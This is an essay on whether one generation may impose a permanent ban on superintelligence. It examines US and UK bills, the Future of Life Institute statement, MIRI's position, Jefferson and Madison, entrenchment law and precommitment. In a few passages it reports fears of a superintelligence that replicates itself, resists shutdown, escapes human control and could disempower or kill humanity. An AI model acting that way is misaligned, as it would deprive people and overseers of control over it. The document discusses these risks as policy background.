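# May One Generation Permanently Ban Superintelligence for Those That Follow?

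## What bans are proposed, and how permanent would they be?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since October 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans on building it, some with no end date. A ban with no end date would mostly affect people who are now children or not yet born. They had no part in making the ban, and they may learn things about the technology that nobody knows now. Whether the present generation has a right to decide for them depends partly on the proposals' terms, because a ban that the next parliament can repeal restricts later generations much less than one that nobody can repeal.

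Supporters of a ban argue that humans could lose control of a superintelligence and, at the extreme, be driven extinct. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who brought a bill on the subject to the House of Commons in September 2026, told MPs that no company, government or individual knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he described it as able to improve and replicate itself and to resist attempts to shut it down. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty and could wipe out humanity.

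A ban could mean forgoing hoped-for gains in medicine, wealth and knowledge. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, lists economic growth, faster breakthroughs in science and medicine, better public services and stronger national security. He was writing about advanced AI in general, not superintelligence, and much of the dispute is about that difference. Many people who want a ban accept that advanced AI could bring every benefit on his list. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), calls superintelligence completely unnecessary and holds that controllable AI tools would deliver the benefits more reliably. If he is right, a ban sacrifices little however long it lasts. But if some diseases could be cured only with a superintelligence, each further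 year of the ban would mean more deaths from them. The length of a ban therefore matters even to someone who is sure that a ban is right today.

Legitimacy here means the right to make a rule that others have reason to accept as binding. It is separate from the rule's wisdom and from its feasibility, meaning whether anyone can pass and enforce it. A parliament may have the right to pass a foolish tax, while a general who seizes power and shuts down a dangerous reactor has acted wisely without gaining any right to make rules. News coverage of the current bills is mostly about feasibility. The American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the British government declined to support Sobel's, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures. This coverage leaves open whether a legislature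 that had the votes would be entitled to bind the people who come after it.

Complaints about legitimacy in this debate are usually aimed at the companies. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, a US-based think tank on AI risk, protests in Hardin's release that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity "if this is OK". His objection would apply even if the systems turned out to be safe. A similar objection applies to a ban, since nobody can ask the people of 2100 about it.

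### How each proposal could end

The best-known proposal is a one-sentence statement published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" a broad consensus among scientists that development will proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public buy-in. Its signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The word "before" makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient, so a later public could keep the prohibition even after both were met. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a scientific consensus exists or whether public support is strong enough. That omission is excusable in a petition but would be a serious gap in a law, because whoever made the judgment would in effect control whether the ban could be lifted.

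The signatories seem to disagree about whether the conditions could ever be met. Russell denies that the proposal is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and treats it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio writes about what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry, by contrast, says that superintelligence would by definition be a power we could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, scientists can never reach the consensus that the statement requires, and the ban would be permanent despite its conditional wording.

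On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill to ban superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence but only "temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI. "Permanently" is the reporter's word, and it distinguishes the ban from the pause, which would last until a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Under the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or entity may develop or deploy superintelligent systems. The summary includes no end date, test for lifting the ban, scheduled review or special protection against repeal. The bill would be an ordinary federal statute, so a later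 Congress could repeal it by the same process used to pass it.

The bill's supporters vary in their commitment to a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed a ban as a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

How much the bill would take from later generations also depends on how it defines superintelligence. Hardin's release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar use a lower threshold, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of domains or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Their definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An indefinite ban that includes machines as capable as people rules out more than one limited to machines far beyond them.

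A full draft of the British bill is available. Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbenchers up to ten minutes to argue for a bill of their own (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI wrote the draft with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The tabled version may differ in detail, but its definition of superintelligence, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, matches ControlAI's almost word for word.

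ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence, whether intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. The prohibition binds the Crown, so the government could not lawfully build a superintelligence either. The offences have no expiry date or review clause, and ministers could not license exceptions, so lifting or relaxing the ban would require a new Act of Parliament.

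The same draft sets time limits or review dates for other measures, but not for the core prohibition. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction ordering a developer to stop a specified activity, but the direction would lapse after six months at most unless the Home Secretary reviewed it and gave Parliament reasons for renewing it. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain "precursor" skills in their systems, such as hacking and manipulating people. The government would have to review its written justification for those precautions at least every six months, and its register of major computing suppliers every year. An annual report to Parliament would cover international risks and progress towards a treaty, but would not have to consider whether the ban itself was still warranted. ControlAI may have left the ban without a time limit deliberately, or may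 only have followed drafting habit, since British criminal offences seldom carry an expiry date.

The draft is also easier to widen than to narrow. The Home Secretary could add precursor skills and lines of forbidden research by regulation, but only another Act of Parliament could shorten the draft's minimum list, which includes the automation of AI research.

The definition of superintelligence in ControlAI's draft might contain an implicit condition for lifting the ban. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, displace or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because the test is danger rather than general intelligence, a system that could outthink everybody alive might be exempt, without any repeal, if it were fundamentally incapable of harming people, as Bengio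 asks in Hardin's release. However, ControlAI has closed off most of this route. Good intentions and voluntary safety codes would be no defence to a charge of intentional development, and work designed to materially improve a system's hacking skill would count as facilitating superintelligence, whatever the finished product might be like. A court might in principle have to decide whether a harmless superintelligence is a superintelligence in law, but it is hard to see how a developer could get that far without committing an offence.

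The draft would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide treaty. ControlAI lists what the treaty should contain: a prohibition, monitoring, verification and enforcement, a way for new states to join, and measures to induce reluctant states to do so. The list omits duration, review and withdrawal. Those terms would affect how permanent the ban is, because Parliament can repeal a British statute but cannot by itself release Britain from its treaty obligations.

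The House of Commons seems not to have debated the bill yet. Stan gave 13 November 2026 as the date for its second reading, the stage at which MPs debate the principle of a bill. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed bills on homes and planning, cancer strategy and health in coastal communities first among that day's private members' bills. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that the Plaid Cymru MP was due to lead the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber six days later. That description would be wrong if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before. Writing for PoliticsHome, Sobel presents the bill as a way to compel the government to reckon with the threat.

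Aguirre has gone further than the statement that his institute published. In his own writing he argues that developers should never take AI past certain levels of capability, and he wants hard limits on computing power to stop them. Saying that something should never happen is a claim about what people ought to do, and it doesn't require a law that later generations cannot change. Most people think that nobody should ever commit murder, yet Parliament could change the British law against murder on any sitting day. Somebody who shares Aguirre's view could likewise write his limits into an ordinary statute, argue for them in every generation, and accept that a later legislature might raise them.

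The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, has campaigned as hard as anyone for a ban and has drafted a treaty to impose one. Yet its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, say that a monitoring regime cannot and should not last forever. They explain this view in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

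They think a ban cannot last forever, because researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways of making AI, or some rogue actor would get around the ban. They also think it should not last forever, because they guess that holding humanity where it stands would require draconian control of people's thoughts and activities. Even if it did not, they would consider it a poor choice, because humanity's descendants "deserve to become whatever they wish to be". They want a ban to buy time, possibly several decades, in which biotechnology could make human researchers intelligent enough to have a chance of managing the transition to superintelligence on the first attempt.

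Only the second of these arguments concerns legitimacy. If permanent enforcement became easy and reliable tomorrow, the worry about rogue actors would disappear, but the claim about what descendants deserve would be just as strong. The plan has its own difficulty, because engineering much smarter humans also means making a large choice on other people's behalf. Still, it is telling that the plan's proponents refuse to ask for a permanent ban, even though they expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods.

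### Five degrees of permanence

A revisable ban has no end date, but later generations can lift it by a known procedure. A conditional ban is a revisable ban that states in advance what must be true before anyone lifts it. An irrevocable ban is designed so that no later decision, by any procedure, can lawfully lift it. Between revisable and irrevocable bans are entrenched ones, which are harder to change than an ordinary law. The table orders bans by what later people would need to end them. The examples in its last three rows are imagined or come from other fields, because none of the proposals above goes that far.

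| Kind of ban | Example | What later people need in order to lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional ban | The Future of Life Institute statement | Satisfaction of the stated conditions, then a decision |
| Ordinary law without expiry | The Sanders–Casar bill; ControlAI's draft | A repealing statute |
| Entrenched law | The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibited alcohol | Another amendment, with the backing of three-quarters of the states |
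| Unamendable clause | The protection of human dignity in Germany's Basic Law | A new constitution, since no amendment can reach the clause |
| Physically irreversible ban | An imagined enforcement system that nobody can switch off | Nothing within their power |

The two lowest rows of permanence differ less than they appear to. If a legislature wrote the Future of Life Institute's two conditions into an ordinary statute, its successors could repeal the statute whether or not the conditions were met. The conditions would serve as advice with some moral weight, and as a public admission that the ban's makers expected it to end. A conditional ban ranks lowest because of that admission, since it would be no easier to repeal than any other statute.

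Entrenchment makes a ban harder to reverse, though history suggests some caution about how long it lasts. Americans wrote the prohibition of alcohol into their Constitution in 1919, which is about as firmly as American law allows, and repealed it in 1933. An unamendable clause is meant to prevent such a repeal by putting a provision beyond the reach of the constitution's own amendment procedure. It is the first row in the table where a later majority, however large, has no lawful way to lift the ban within the existing order. A physically irreversible ban does not depend on law at all, so later people could repeal it unanimously and still be bound by it.

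Cappelletti's "permanently" belongs in the second row. A permanent ban in the current bills would last until it was repealed. Journalists use the word similarly when they call a tax cut permanent, meaning that Congress has set no date for it to lapse, and Congress has undone permanent tax cuts fairly often.

The gravest objections to a permanent ban are that it rules people without their consent, prevents them from correcting a mistake, and fixes one generation's values for all the others. These objections apply fully to an unamendable clause and to a ban that nobody can physically undo, and partly to an entrenched law. They are much weaker against an ordinary statute, because a later majority that dislikes the ban can repeal it. They still have some force there, because repeal in the United States requires both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each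 house to override a veto. A determined minority could therefore keep the ban in place long after most voters had turned against it.

An ordinary statute can also have effects that repeal would not undo. Under ControlAI's draft, a court that convicts somebody of developing a superintelligence must order the forfeiture and destruction of the relevant models, training data, source code, specialised hardware and research records, except what investigators need as evidence. Sanders and Casar would have their new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that exists. If Parliament or Congress repealed the law thirty years later, whatever had been destroyed would still be gone. This is far less permanent than the bottom row of the table, since people can generally work out again what they worked out before, and MIRI expects AI research to continue slowly under any ban. But even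 after repeal, a later generation would face the delay and expense of redoing the work.

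## May one generation make law for the next?

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote to James Madison to ask whether one generation has a right to bind another. He believed nobody had raised the question before. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, finds that much of the letter was commonplace at the time, including its main principle, that the earth belongs to the living. But Jefferson drew an unusually exact conclusion from that principle, that every law expires after 19 years. If he was right, a ban on superintelligence passed in 2026 would lose its authority in 2045 even if nobody repealed it.

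### Jefferson's 19 years

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argues that the living hold the earth in usufruct, meaning they may use it and enjoy its produce without owning it outright. A landowner's claim ends when he dies, and the next holder takes the land under the rules of their society. The landowner therefore has no natural right to burden the land with his debts. If he had one, he could use up the produce of several generations to come. A society may still make an heir pay, because it has authority over its members. But nothing has authority over two successive generations, so Jefferson concludes that generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

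To find out how long a generation's authority lasts, Jefferson imagines people who are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could take on debts lasting 34 years, and at 54 debts lasting only one. Real people die and come of age every day, so he looks for the moment when most of the adults who made a decision are dead. He uses a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with that many births a year, and deaths at those ages, would have a steady population of 617,703, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years.

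The number depends on how long people live. The median adult in Britain today is about fifty and can expect to live another thirty-odd years, so by the same method a British ban passed in 2026 would last until the late 2050s.

Most of the letter is about debt. Jefferson asks whether the French would have to surrender their country to Genoese bankers if two dead kings had borrowed so much that the interest took the nation's entire rent, and he answers no. He then extends the argument to constitutions and laws in a single paragraph, but this step is weaker than he makes it look. A debt of this kind takes from later people to pay for the pleasures of earlier ones, whereas a generation that banned superintelligence would give up the same cures and wealth as its descendants. Jefferson's objection to a generation consuming what belongs to its children applies to a reckless attempt to build superintelligence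 at least as well as it applies to a ban.

A ban might be good for later generations, though, and still be a decision someone else made for them. *Legitimate Intergenerational Constitutionalism* (2016) raises this worry about constitutional clauses that protect future generations. Because constitutions are hard to amend, such clauses may threaten the sovereignty of the people they are meant to help, and may suit them badly once circumstances and interests have changed.

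Two of Jefferson's contemporaries shared his principle but not his expiry date for laws. Thomas Paine, in *Rights of Man* (1791), attacked the English Parliament for having submitted itself and its posterity "for ever" to William and Mary a century earlier. He called governing from beyond the grave a tyranny. Yet he thought an old law could stay in force, because the living's choice not to repeal it counted as consent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, wrote a draft constitution in 1793 that denied that one generation may subject later ones to its laws and scheduled a convention to revise the constitution in its twentieth year. Paine's argument gives no reason to object to the current British and American bills, since later legislatures could repeal either. Condorcet would presumably have wanted a review date, which neither bill has for its central prohibition.

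### Madison's reply

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He admired the idea but doubted that it was practical. He argued that a constitution that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, create new factions, and risk leaving the country without a government between constitutions. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them. Supporters of the old rules would fight supporters of new ones, and as each deadline approached, property would lose value and industrious people would have less reason to work.

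Madison also argued that the living owe something to the dead. In his view, nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, and whoever enjoys the improvements that earlier people made takes on obligations in return. Some debts also benefit later generations, such as a debt taken on to repel a conquest that would have done harm for generations. Madison held that the burdens one generation passes on should not exceed the benefits.

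Supporters of a superintelligence ban could make almost the same argument, since they too want to prevent a disaster that would fall on their descendants. But a war debt is a definite sum that later people can finish paying, while a ban with no end date would keep depriving them of whatever benefits superintelligence would have brought. Nobody can now estimate how large those benefits would be for the people of 2100. A ban might therefore pass Madison's test today and fail it a century later, which is a reason to allow for later review.

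His practical objection to automatic expiry, however, is even stronger for superintelligence than for property. Companies and governments could prepare for the day the ban lapsed, and its opponents would only have to delay a renewal. A legislature could restore property law after a gap of a few months, but it might be unable to do anything about a superintelligence built in the meantime.

Jefferson had anticipated the reply that a generation is already free if it can repeal the laws it inherits. He wrote that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to having laws expire, because the people cannot all assemble, they are unequally represented, their representatives are sometimes corrupt, factions capture public councils, and every proposal has to get past various checks. A majority may therefore want to repeal a law for years without managing to. If the law expired by itself, the majority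 would only need to refuse to renew it.

Madison accepted that being able to repeal a law protects people from oppression less well than being able to refuse its renewal. But he pointed out that the obstacles to repealing bad laws would also make it harder to renew laws that people need. Suppose that 45 per cent of a legislature, well placed on its committees, can block any bill. Those members could keep a ban that lasts until repeal, or end one that lapses unless renewed, against the wishes of the other 55 per cent. Since either rule gives a minority this power, the choice depends on whether wrongly keeping the ban or wrongly ending it would do more harm, a question that Jefferson's principle about the living and the dead does not help to answer.

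### Overlapping lives and silent consent

David Hume had already described the problem with treating generations as separate in "Of the Original Contract" (1748). If people came and went like silkworms and butterflies, one whole generation at a time, each generation could choose its own government. But people die and are born every hour, so he argued that newcomers have to accept the existing order if there is to be any stability. Similarly, many of the people who voted on a ban in 2026 would still be voting in 2045, alongside people who had been children or unborn when it passed.

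Generations overlap, so the boundary between them is blurred, but someone born in 2090 will still have had no say in a law passed in 2026. Jefferson's scheme doesn't fully solve this either. Agmon points out in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* that people who come of age just after a vote, and people who voted on the losing side, would still live under laws they never agreed to. If actual consent were necessary, hardly any law would be legitimate, however new.

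Madison saw the same difficulty and relied on tacit consent, the idea that people who do not object to a law have agreed to it. Without it, he argued, a society would have to re-enact every law by unanimous vote whenever a new member came of age, or get each newcomer's express agreement to majority rule. Hume had mocked a version of this argument, writing that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

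Hume's sailor has no reasonable way to refuse, so his silence is not evidence of consent. If voters leave a ban in place for fifty years when they could repeal it, they probably find it tolerable, although apathy or a blocked committee would produce the same result. No one can infer even that much when voters have no power to repeal the ban, so Madison's defence of inherited law, which relies on tacit consent, does not support an irrevocable one.

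In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003), the philosopher Michael Otsuka starts from John Locke's view that political authority depends on consent, which makes the laws of a dead generation hard to justify. He allows that people can consent to a government by living under it, but only if they choose where to live from a position of rough equality. By that standard, a British ban would have more legitimate authority over a British engineer who could move abroad than a worldwide ban, which she could not escape by moving.

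Futility Closet's *Sunrise, Sunset* (2016) quotes the philosopher Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli, who asks what binding force a constitution can have for people who took no part in discussing or approving it. Tremmel (2017) reports in *Constitutions as Intergenerational Contracts* that Muñiz-Fraticelli considers a constitution perpetual if it has no expiry date and does not provide for its own abolition, even if it includes an amendment procedure. Applied to statutes, this definition would cover both current bills. Tremmel's own standard is that everyone subject to a constitution should be able to influence it, which is easier to achieve than consent. A ban that voters can repeal meets that standard.

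The American legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld argues in *Freedom and Time* (2001) that a people governs itself by making commitments and living by them over time, not only by following its present wishes. A person who dropped every resolution when her mood changed would be no freer for it, and Rubenfeld thinks the same is true of a nation, which can keep a commitment it made in an earlier century. On this view, a law's age alone doesn't make it foreign to the people living under it, and a superintelligence ban could become a project that several generations share. But people keep a commitment partly by choosing not to abandon it, so if nobody could lift the ban, its survival wouldn't show that anyone was still committed to it.

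Philosophers disagree about how freely a living generation may change the constitution it inherits. Alessandro Ferrara holds that past, present and future generations jointly author a constitution, so the living may not rewrite it entirely as they please. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, defends the opposing view that each generation is sovereign in its turn. Ferrara's view offers some support for making a ban hard to repeal, but less for making it irrevocable, because if future people are authors too, the generation of 2026 has no better claim than they do to write the final version.

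### Can a legislature bind its successors?

Under the British constitution, no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change (UK Parliament, *Parliament's authority*). Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, explains that the traditional rule covers both the content of later laws and the procedure for making them. If MPs added a clause to ControlAI's draft forbidding repeal of the ban, or requiring a two-thirds majority for it, a later Parliament could repeal both the clause and the ban by a majority of one.

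Parliament can, however, make a law somewhat harder to remove by accident. When two Acts conflict, British courts normally apply the later one and treat the earlier one as repealed where they conflict, even if MPs never mentioned it. The courts make an exception for constitutional statutes. Young gives the example of an Act that guarantees women equal pay. If that Act were constitutional, a later Act that awarded male firefighters higher wages would not override it unless Parliament made its intention clear. A superintelligence ban with the same status would survive a careless clause in a later technology Act, but Parliament could still repeal it by name. Young adds that it is often unclear how judges decide which statutes qualify.

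A few judges have suggested that Parliament's power has limits. In the *Jackson* case, Lord Steyn said that the courts might have to consider whether even a sovereign Parliament could abolish judicial review. Young notes that such remarks concern extreme attacks on the courts or the right to vote, and do not bind later judges. The remarks would do little to help a ban's defenders unless a court accepted that permitting superintelligence was an attack of that kind. The legal scholar Ian Loveland goes further and imagines a Supreme Court judgment in which an entrenched Act on Britain's withdrawal from the European Union prevails over a later Act that Parliament passed in the ordinary way. No British court has yet given such a judgment.

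American law has a similar rule. In 1879 the Supreme Court refused to let Ohio's legislature make the town of Canfield the permanent seat of its county. The rule's prominent critics include Posner and Vermeule (2002), who argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that legislatures should be free to bind their successors, subject to the Constitution's other limits. Their running example is a law that forbids bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority for repeal. A later simple majority might try to repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the bicycle rule, so Posner and Vermeule would require a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement too.

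Some people think entrenchment can be useful because it makes promises credible. Lenders may accept lower interest from a government that cannot easily repudiate its debts. An entrenched superintelligence ban might similarly give companies less reason to prepare for repeal and foreign governments more reason to trust that it would last.

Critics of entrenchment object that every legislature has equal authority, so an earlier one cannot command a later one. Posner and Vermeule reply that if all legislatures may entrench laws, all are formally equal. They add that nobody objects to expiry clauses, which also let an earlier legislature settle what happens later. Neither reply is very satisfying. If the Congress of 2026 settles the question of superintelligence for good, the power to settle some other question for good does little to compensate the Congress of 2060. And a later Congress that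 regrets an expiry clause can pass the law again by an ordinary majority, which entrenchment would prevent.

Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes another objection, from the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. They argue that a statute which disables later legislatures functions as a constitutional restraint, so Congress would be amending the Constitution without the approval of the states. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute is a different instrument, because it cannot enlarge the government's powers or take away constitutional rights, and an amendment could still overturn it. That is correct, but a majority that wanted superintelligence in 2060 would need a constitutional amendment to undo what an earlier majority had done by statute.

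Posner and Vermeule's most interesting argument compares the two-thirds rule with gravel. A legislature may replace a park's smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority that wants bicycles back will have to pay for new paving. Posner and Vermeule ask why, if the law allows one legislature to burden another physically, it shouldn't also allow institutional burdens. The comparison shows how much any legislature constrains its successors without entrenching anything. But a simple majority can decide that new paving is worth the money, whereas under the two-thirds rule a minority of just over a third can block a change however much the majority is willing to spend.

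They also cite Madison, who listed laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will as a separate class. His letter gives their case only limited support, because the examples he discusses of this class are debts and obligations that come with inherited improvements, where somebody has already provided something in return. An ordinary domestic ban on superintelligence would involve no such exchange.

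Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, thinks much of this debate is beside the point. The Constitution lets each house of Congress determine its own rules, so if a later Congress passed a repeal by simple majority and declared it valid, the earlier statute could not stop it. Soft entrenchment, Doran's term for making change harder without forbidding it, is everywhere, but it isn't always very strong. In 2011, for example, Congress capped discretionary spending for a decade, and later Congresses relaxed the caps in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

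Doran's argument also applies to a ban that stated conditions for its own repeal. He cites the legal scholar Julian Eule, who classified entrenched laws by whether they forbid repeal absolutely, require a special procedure for it, forbid it for a fixed period, or forbid it until some event occurs. A statute that prohibited repeal until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe would belong to the last group. If Doran is right, Congress could enact such a condition, but later Congresses could repeal the ban before the condition was met.

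### Complaints that repeal would not answer

The complaint that later people never agreed to a ban applies to every inherited law, including the law against murder. The power to repeal a law doesn't completely answer this complaint, but the complaint is no reason to think a superintelligence ban is worse than other laws. Jefferson's complaint about inertia also applies to every inherited law, and it is stronger where repeal is harder. It is fairly weak in Britain, where a government with a Commons majority can usually pass a bill, and stronger in the United States. Only a law that nobody can repeal gives later people less authority than its makers had and makes it impossible to treat their silence as consent.

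Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, doubts that lawmakers rule later generations, because he takes ruling to require enforcement. A state can forbid its citizens to do something abroad and punish them when they come home, but police in 2026 cannot arrest someone who breaks the law in 2120. Only officials alive then can do that, and they may prefer to change the law or ignore it. Gosseries concludes that passing rules on to later people does not amount to ruling them. He finds it plausible that the living implicitly re-enact whatever old laws they keep.

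A defendant in 2120 might not be convinced that the dead have no part in ruling her. The judge who imprisoned her under the ban would be carrying out an instruction from 2026, much as an executor carries out a dead person's will. If Parliament could have repealed the ban, she could still fairly blame the living for her sentence. But if no lawful repeal were possible, the judge could spare her only by defying the law, and the dead legislators would seem to have a part in ruling her.

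Gosseries makes a partial exception for what he calls enforcement through deprivation, in which one generation takes away a later one's means of breaking its rules. One of his examples is opposition to research on some forms of AI. Destroying models and research records under ControlAI's draft would also count, and a later generation could still justifiably complain about that after repealing the law.

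But the same complaint applies to building superintelligence. Gosseries observes that destroying an island keeps people off it more reliably than a law against landing there. He also asks why a generation should need democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice cream but not to decide whether humanity survives. If a superintelligence killed everyone or took permanent control, it would deprive later people of far more than a ban could, even though no one had made a law for them. Future people cannot vote on either course, so their lack of a vote is not by itself a reason to permit superintelligence rather than ban it.

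## Is a permanent ban a promise to oneself or a command to others?

Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices to prevent an expected mistake. A drinker does this when she gives a friend her car keys before a party. She can hardly complain at midnight that he is taking away her freedom, since she asked him to keep them. Some writers think a constitution restrains a people in much the same way. If they are right, a superintelligence ban that later voters could not lift might still be a restriction those voters had placed on themselves, as members of the same people that enacted it.

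### Binding oneself

The usual example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the island. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster treats this as an imperfect kind of rationality. A perfectly rational man would listen and stay on board without being tied, but Ulysses knows he is weak and needs the ropes. On Elster's analysis, a person precommits when she makes one decision now in order to make another more likely later. She has to do it deliberately, so a smoker who throws out her cigarettes has precommitted, but leaving them at home by accident doesn't count. She also has to change something outside her own head, because someone who has repeatedly broken her resolutions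 has little reason to trust a new one.

*Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter in Elster's later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), describes why and how people bind themselves. They want protection against passion, changes in their preferences, and inconsistency over time, such as dropping a long-term plan when a smaller reward comes near. They remove an option, penalize it, delay it, or avoid finding out about it. Legislators could use all four devices against superintelligence. Under ControlAI's draft, courts would remove options by destroying illegal models and penalize development by imprisoning developers. A waiting period before repeal would add delay, and secrecy about dangerous research would keep people from finding out what they could build. The justification for these devices is harder to carry over, because it depends on whose choices they restrict.

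Even for one person, the justification is not simple. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the American economist Schelling (1982) recalls an early film of *Moby Dick* in which three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg with a hot iron. Ahab begs them not to. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, since in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards, but he then wondered what those thanks would prove. If a surgeon hurts one patient to save another, the second patient's gratitude does not show that the surgeon did right, and the Ahab who suffers and the Ahab who survives may be like those two patients.

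Schelling also noticed that he was not impartial. He wrote about getting up in the morning only when he was awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented". Debates about a permanent ban have a similar bias, because only people alive now take part. Even if people in 2150 were grateful for the ban, their gratitude would be weak evidence that it was right, because they would have grown up under it and known nothing else. Elster remarks that almost any scheme of education can produce adults who approve of it.

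Schelling points out that American law does not enforce promises that people make to themselves. A patient cannot legally oblige a weight-loss clinic to hold her when she asks to leave. Every promise needs a recipient, who may release the person who made it, so someone who promises herself never to smoke can release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. Schelling thought the law might do more to help such people, perhaps by letting them join a register of customers whom bartenders may not serve.

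But Schelling saw dangers in this. The wrong self might act first and protect its own bad habits, and employers or judges might press people into "voluntary" vows. A smoker who had arranged to pay a forfeit if caught smoking might later learn that she was dying anyway, or somebody might develop harmless tobacco. He wondered whether anyone could design a way out of a commitment meant to have none. A superintelligence that people knew how to control would be the equivalent of harmless tobacco, and an irrevocable ban would forbid that too.

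In psychiatry these are practical questions. In a Ulysses contract, a person makes a commitment and tells others to enforce it even if she later objects. Supporters have promoted such contracts since the 1970s for people with episodic severe mental illness, according to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*. In the usual form, described in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient and a member of her treatment team sign a directive in which she consents in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment. She cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, while German law does not.

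In *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, Gergel and Owen (2015) explain why somebody might want a Ulysses contract. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that her next manic episode will almost certainly do her enormous damage, and may prefer that people she trusts force treatment on her, even though it would be traumatic. The main worry is how doctors can be sure that she has lost the capacity to decide, especially if they step in early. The case for overruling a patient is much weaker if she is probably still competent. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* opposes the contracts for people with that disorder.

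Taken together, these cases suggest five conditions under which an earlier choice may override a later one:

- The person who makes the choice is the same person who lives under it.
- She expects a particular lapse of judgment.
- She is thinking clearly when she chooses.
- The restriction ends once the danger has passed.
- She can trust whoever enforces it.

### From one person to a people

Spinoza compared kings with Ulysses long before Elster did, in a passage that *Ulysses Unbound* quotes. He was defending laws so firmly established that even a king could not repeal them. He argued that ministers who refuse a royal order to break these fundamental laws are still obeying the king, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him. That makes sense while the king who accepted the laws is on the throne, but his grandson never asked anyone to restrain him.

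Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can allow a constitutional convention to pre-empt the consent of later generations. He answers that constitutional rules give people powers as well as taking them away. He compares them with the rules of grammar, which make it possible to say things. A crowd cannot decide anything until it has settled who votes and how to count the votes, and it could never get on to other business if those questions were always open. So founders who make the basic procedures hard to change help later generations act together.

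Holmes's argument is a good defence of fixed election rules, but a superintelligence ban is different because voters can debate and decide things without one. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes settling on a procedure, which leaves the outcome open, from precommitment, which rules out particular outcomes in advance. Holmes's argument would cover the ban only if superintelligence threatened a people's ability to govern itself at all, and the ban's supporters would have to show that separately.

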